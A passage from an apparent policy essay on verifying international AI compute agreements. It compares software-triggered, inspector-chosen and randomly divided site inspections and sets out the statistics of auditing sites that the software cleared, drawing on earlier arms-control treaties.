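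In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a joint US–Chinese secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with other evidence and request access when the evidence pointed to a breach. He argues that technical methods cannot determine who should judge ambiguous evidence, because that depends on whom the governments trust.

### Who inspected under earlier treaties

Past treaties offer some guidance on whom governments have trusted to check compliance. At a workshop in April 2026, two groups of researchers used the same Uppsala University database, which covers 99 verification arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states. In the 38 arrangements with more parties, states inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty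 carried out inspections in 26%, and an existing outside body did so in 21%.

International bodies had a larger role when one party challenged another's compliance. They carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they ran only 21 of the 99 arrangements. If all 13 challenge verifications were among the 99 arrangements, about 43% of the arrangements run by international bodies provided for challenges, compared with 5% of those in which states inspected each other.

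Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when states are in dispute. This is plausible, but their data cover what treaties set up, not how well inspectors chose their targets. Thirteen cases is also a very small sample, and several may come from the same treaty. The published figures also don't show who picked the sites. In a challenge inspection, the accusing government may name the site while the international body may only send the team.

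In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found in the same data that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They propose a new inspectorate for AI that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send people to investigate anomalies.

### Three rules for choosing sites

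An AI inspectorate would probably have few visits to allocate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive, and governments also limit visits for political reasons. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle some doubtful signals. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

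Software could choose the sites for such visits, or inspectors could choose them with the software's advice. The inspectorate could also divide its visits among sites that the software ranks highly, sites that inspectors pick and sites drawn at random.

| | Software decides | Inspectors decide with its advice | Visits divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good for violations that resemble what the software was built to find | Better only if inspectors know something that the software does not | Fewer ordinary violations, but some chance of finding unusual ones |
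| Consistency | High | Low, since two inspectors may read the same case differently | High except for the inspectors' share |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor once a state learns the rule | Depends on how predictable the inspectors are | Good if the list of sites is short |
| Accountability | States can examine the rule in advance, but nobody may answer for a bad choice | A named person can give reasons, unless they are secret | The inspectorate can compare the results of each share |
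| Intrusion | Constant data from every site | Less data, but each visit may look like an accusation | Some visits to states that nobody suspects |

#### Automatic triggers

The best argument for letting software decide when to inspect is that no government would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the suspect, so they want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. This would also answer some complaints about bias, because the same reading would have the same consequence in every country.

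Such a trigger would work best at declared data centres, where instruments can take the same measurements every day, but it would need a very low rate of false alarms. If software checked 1,000 data centres daily and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, it would send inspectors on a needless trip every day. Keeping needless trips to ten a year would require no more than one false alarm in 36,500 checks. A threshold that strict might miss real violations, and a state that knew the threshold could keep its activity just below it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work, and whoever does it will exercise much of the discretion that an automatic trigger is supposed to remove.

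An automatic system is also not necessarily less intrusive than a human one. Daley warns that regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis. Software might later extract more from stored data than anyone expected when the parties agreed to share it. He wants the inspected state to be able to verify what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed.

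#### Inspectors with better information

When inspectors have information that the software lacks, they should make the decision. Large AI projects involve many people who could provide such information. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, though they expect automation could reduce the number of staff a project needs. If an engineer reports that her employer has moved chips to an unmarked warehouse, an inspector should be able to go there, even if the software ranks it low.

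The evidence from Boston restaurants and bail courts suggests that, without such information, most people would choose worse than the ranking, though a few would do better. This rule is also the most open to the charge that inspectors target countries they dislike. Written reasons help, but an inspector who acts on a confidential tip can't publish her reasons without endangering the source. A small panel from several countries could review the tip in private and hold her accountable without exposing the source.

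#### Dividing the visits

A violator who knows the software's blind spot can avoid visits that follow its ranking. Random visits give that violator some chance of getting caught, but the chance depends on the number of unflagged sites. Suppose an inspectorate makes 50 visits a year to a list of 1,000 sites, of which the software flags 100. If every visit goes to a flagged site, a violator at a flagged site has a 50% chance of being visited and a violator at an unflagged site has none. Moving ten visits to randomly chosen unflagged sites lowers the chance at a flagged site to 40% and raises the chance at an unflagged site to only 1.1%. If there were just 50 unflagged sites, the same ten visits would raise it to 20%.

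Random visits are therefore a good deterrent when the list of sites is short, such as the declared data centres with large numbers of AI chips. If the list has thousands of sites, an inspectorate would get more from visits based on tips, and should keep a few random ones mainly to learn what the software fails to detect.

The draw has to be beyond suspicion. Patton and Podvig describe a method for a state to prove that some of its missile silos are empty. The state makes a declaration protected by cryptography, and a public random-number generator helps to select the silo it must open for satellites to see. An inspectorate could also use public random numbers for its draw. Its staff could not then steer the draw towards a disliked country, and a government could not plausibly complain that they had.

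Dividing the visits also lets the inspectorate compare inspectors' own picks with the ranked sites, which neither of the other rules allows. If the picks turn up violations more often over several years, they should get a larger share of visits, and if less often, a smaller one. If violations are rare, this comparison could take a long time, so the inspectorate might also have to count lesser findings, such as chips missing from a register. A divided rule seems the best of the three for declared data centres. It is less useful for undeclared ones, because they are not on the list from which sites are drawn at random, and inspectors' information matters more.

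### Auditing what the software cleared

Random visits to sites without a flag also test the software. If a share *p* of those cleared sites are in violation, the chance that *n* random visits find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the visits would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time. The table assumes that every visit is a perfect check and finds no violation.

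| Cleared sites visited | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If three visits to cleared sites find no violations, well over half of the cleared sites could still have them. Moscow and Washington argued in 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and New START allowed 18. Those inspections had other purposes, but they indicate how many visits rival governments are willing to discuss, and an audit would get only a fraction of that number. At three random visits a year, an inspectorate would need 20 years to make 60. By then it would have replaced the software several times, and the early visits would provide little evidence about the version in use.

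Finding no violations at 60 sites is much more informative when the list of cleared sites is short. For the roughly 9,500 cleared sites in the earlier hypothetical, a bound of 4.9% would still allow more than 450 violations. If there were only 100 cleared sites, inspectors could rule out four or more violations with 95% confidence.

#### Re-reading images instead of visiting

Asking a second analyst to re-read cleared images is much cheaper than sending a team, and it doesn't require the inspected state's permission. It is a weaker audit because the image may not show a violation, or the analyst may miss one that it does show. If the analyst recognises only a share *s* of violations, the upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/*s*.

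Participants in the Sandia letter experiments achieved roughly 40% on targets that the model had missed. If *s* is 40%, 60 re-readings that find nothing give an upper bound of 12%, compared with 4.9% for 60 visits. But an office that can afford 60 visits could pay for many more re-readings, and 600 that find nothing would lower the bound to 1.2%, so on these numbers re-reading gives more assurance for the money.

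Nobody knows *s* for the violations that matter most. The Wisconsin researchers could see only one of the 13 spreadings that their software had missed. If *s* were one in 13, even 600 re-readings would leave an upper bound of 6.5%, which is higher than the bound from 60 visits. For a data centre deep underground, *s* may be zero, in which case re-reading more images would not help. An inspectorate could use seeded images to estimate *s*, but only for the kinds of violation it has already discovered.

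A disguise may also fool both the software and the re-reader. The office should at least keep her from knowing that the software cleared the image, by mixing cleared and flagged images in the same batch. A visitor to the site can find a different kind of evidence, such as the hum of cooling fans behind a door. Under an arrangement like Morić and Korda's, nobody could visit, so re-reading would be the main way left to check what the software had cleared.
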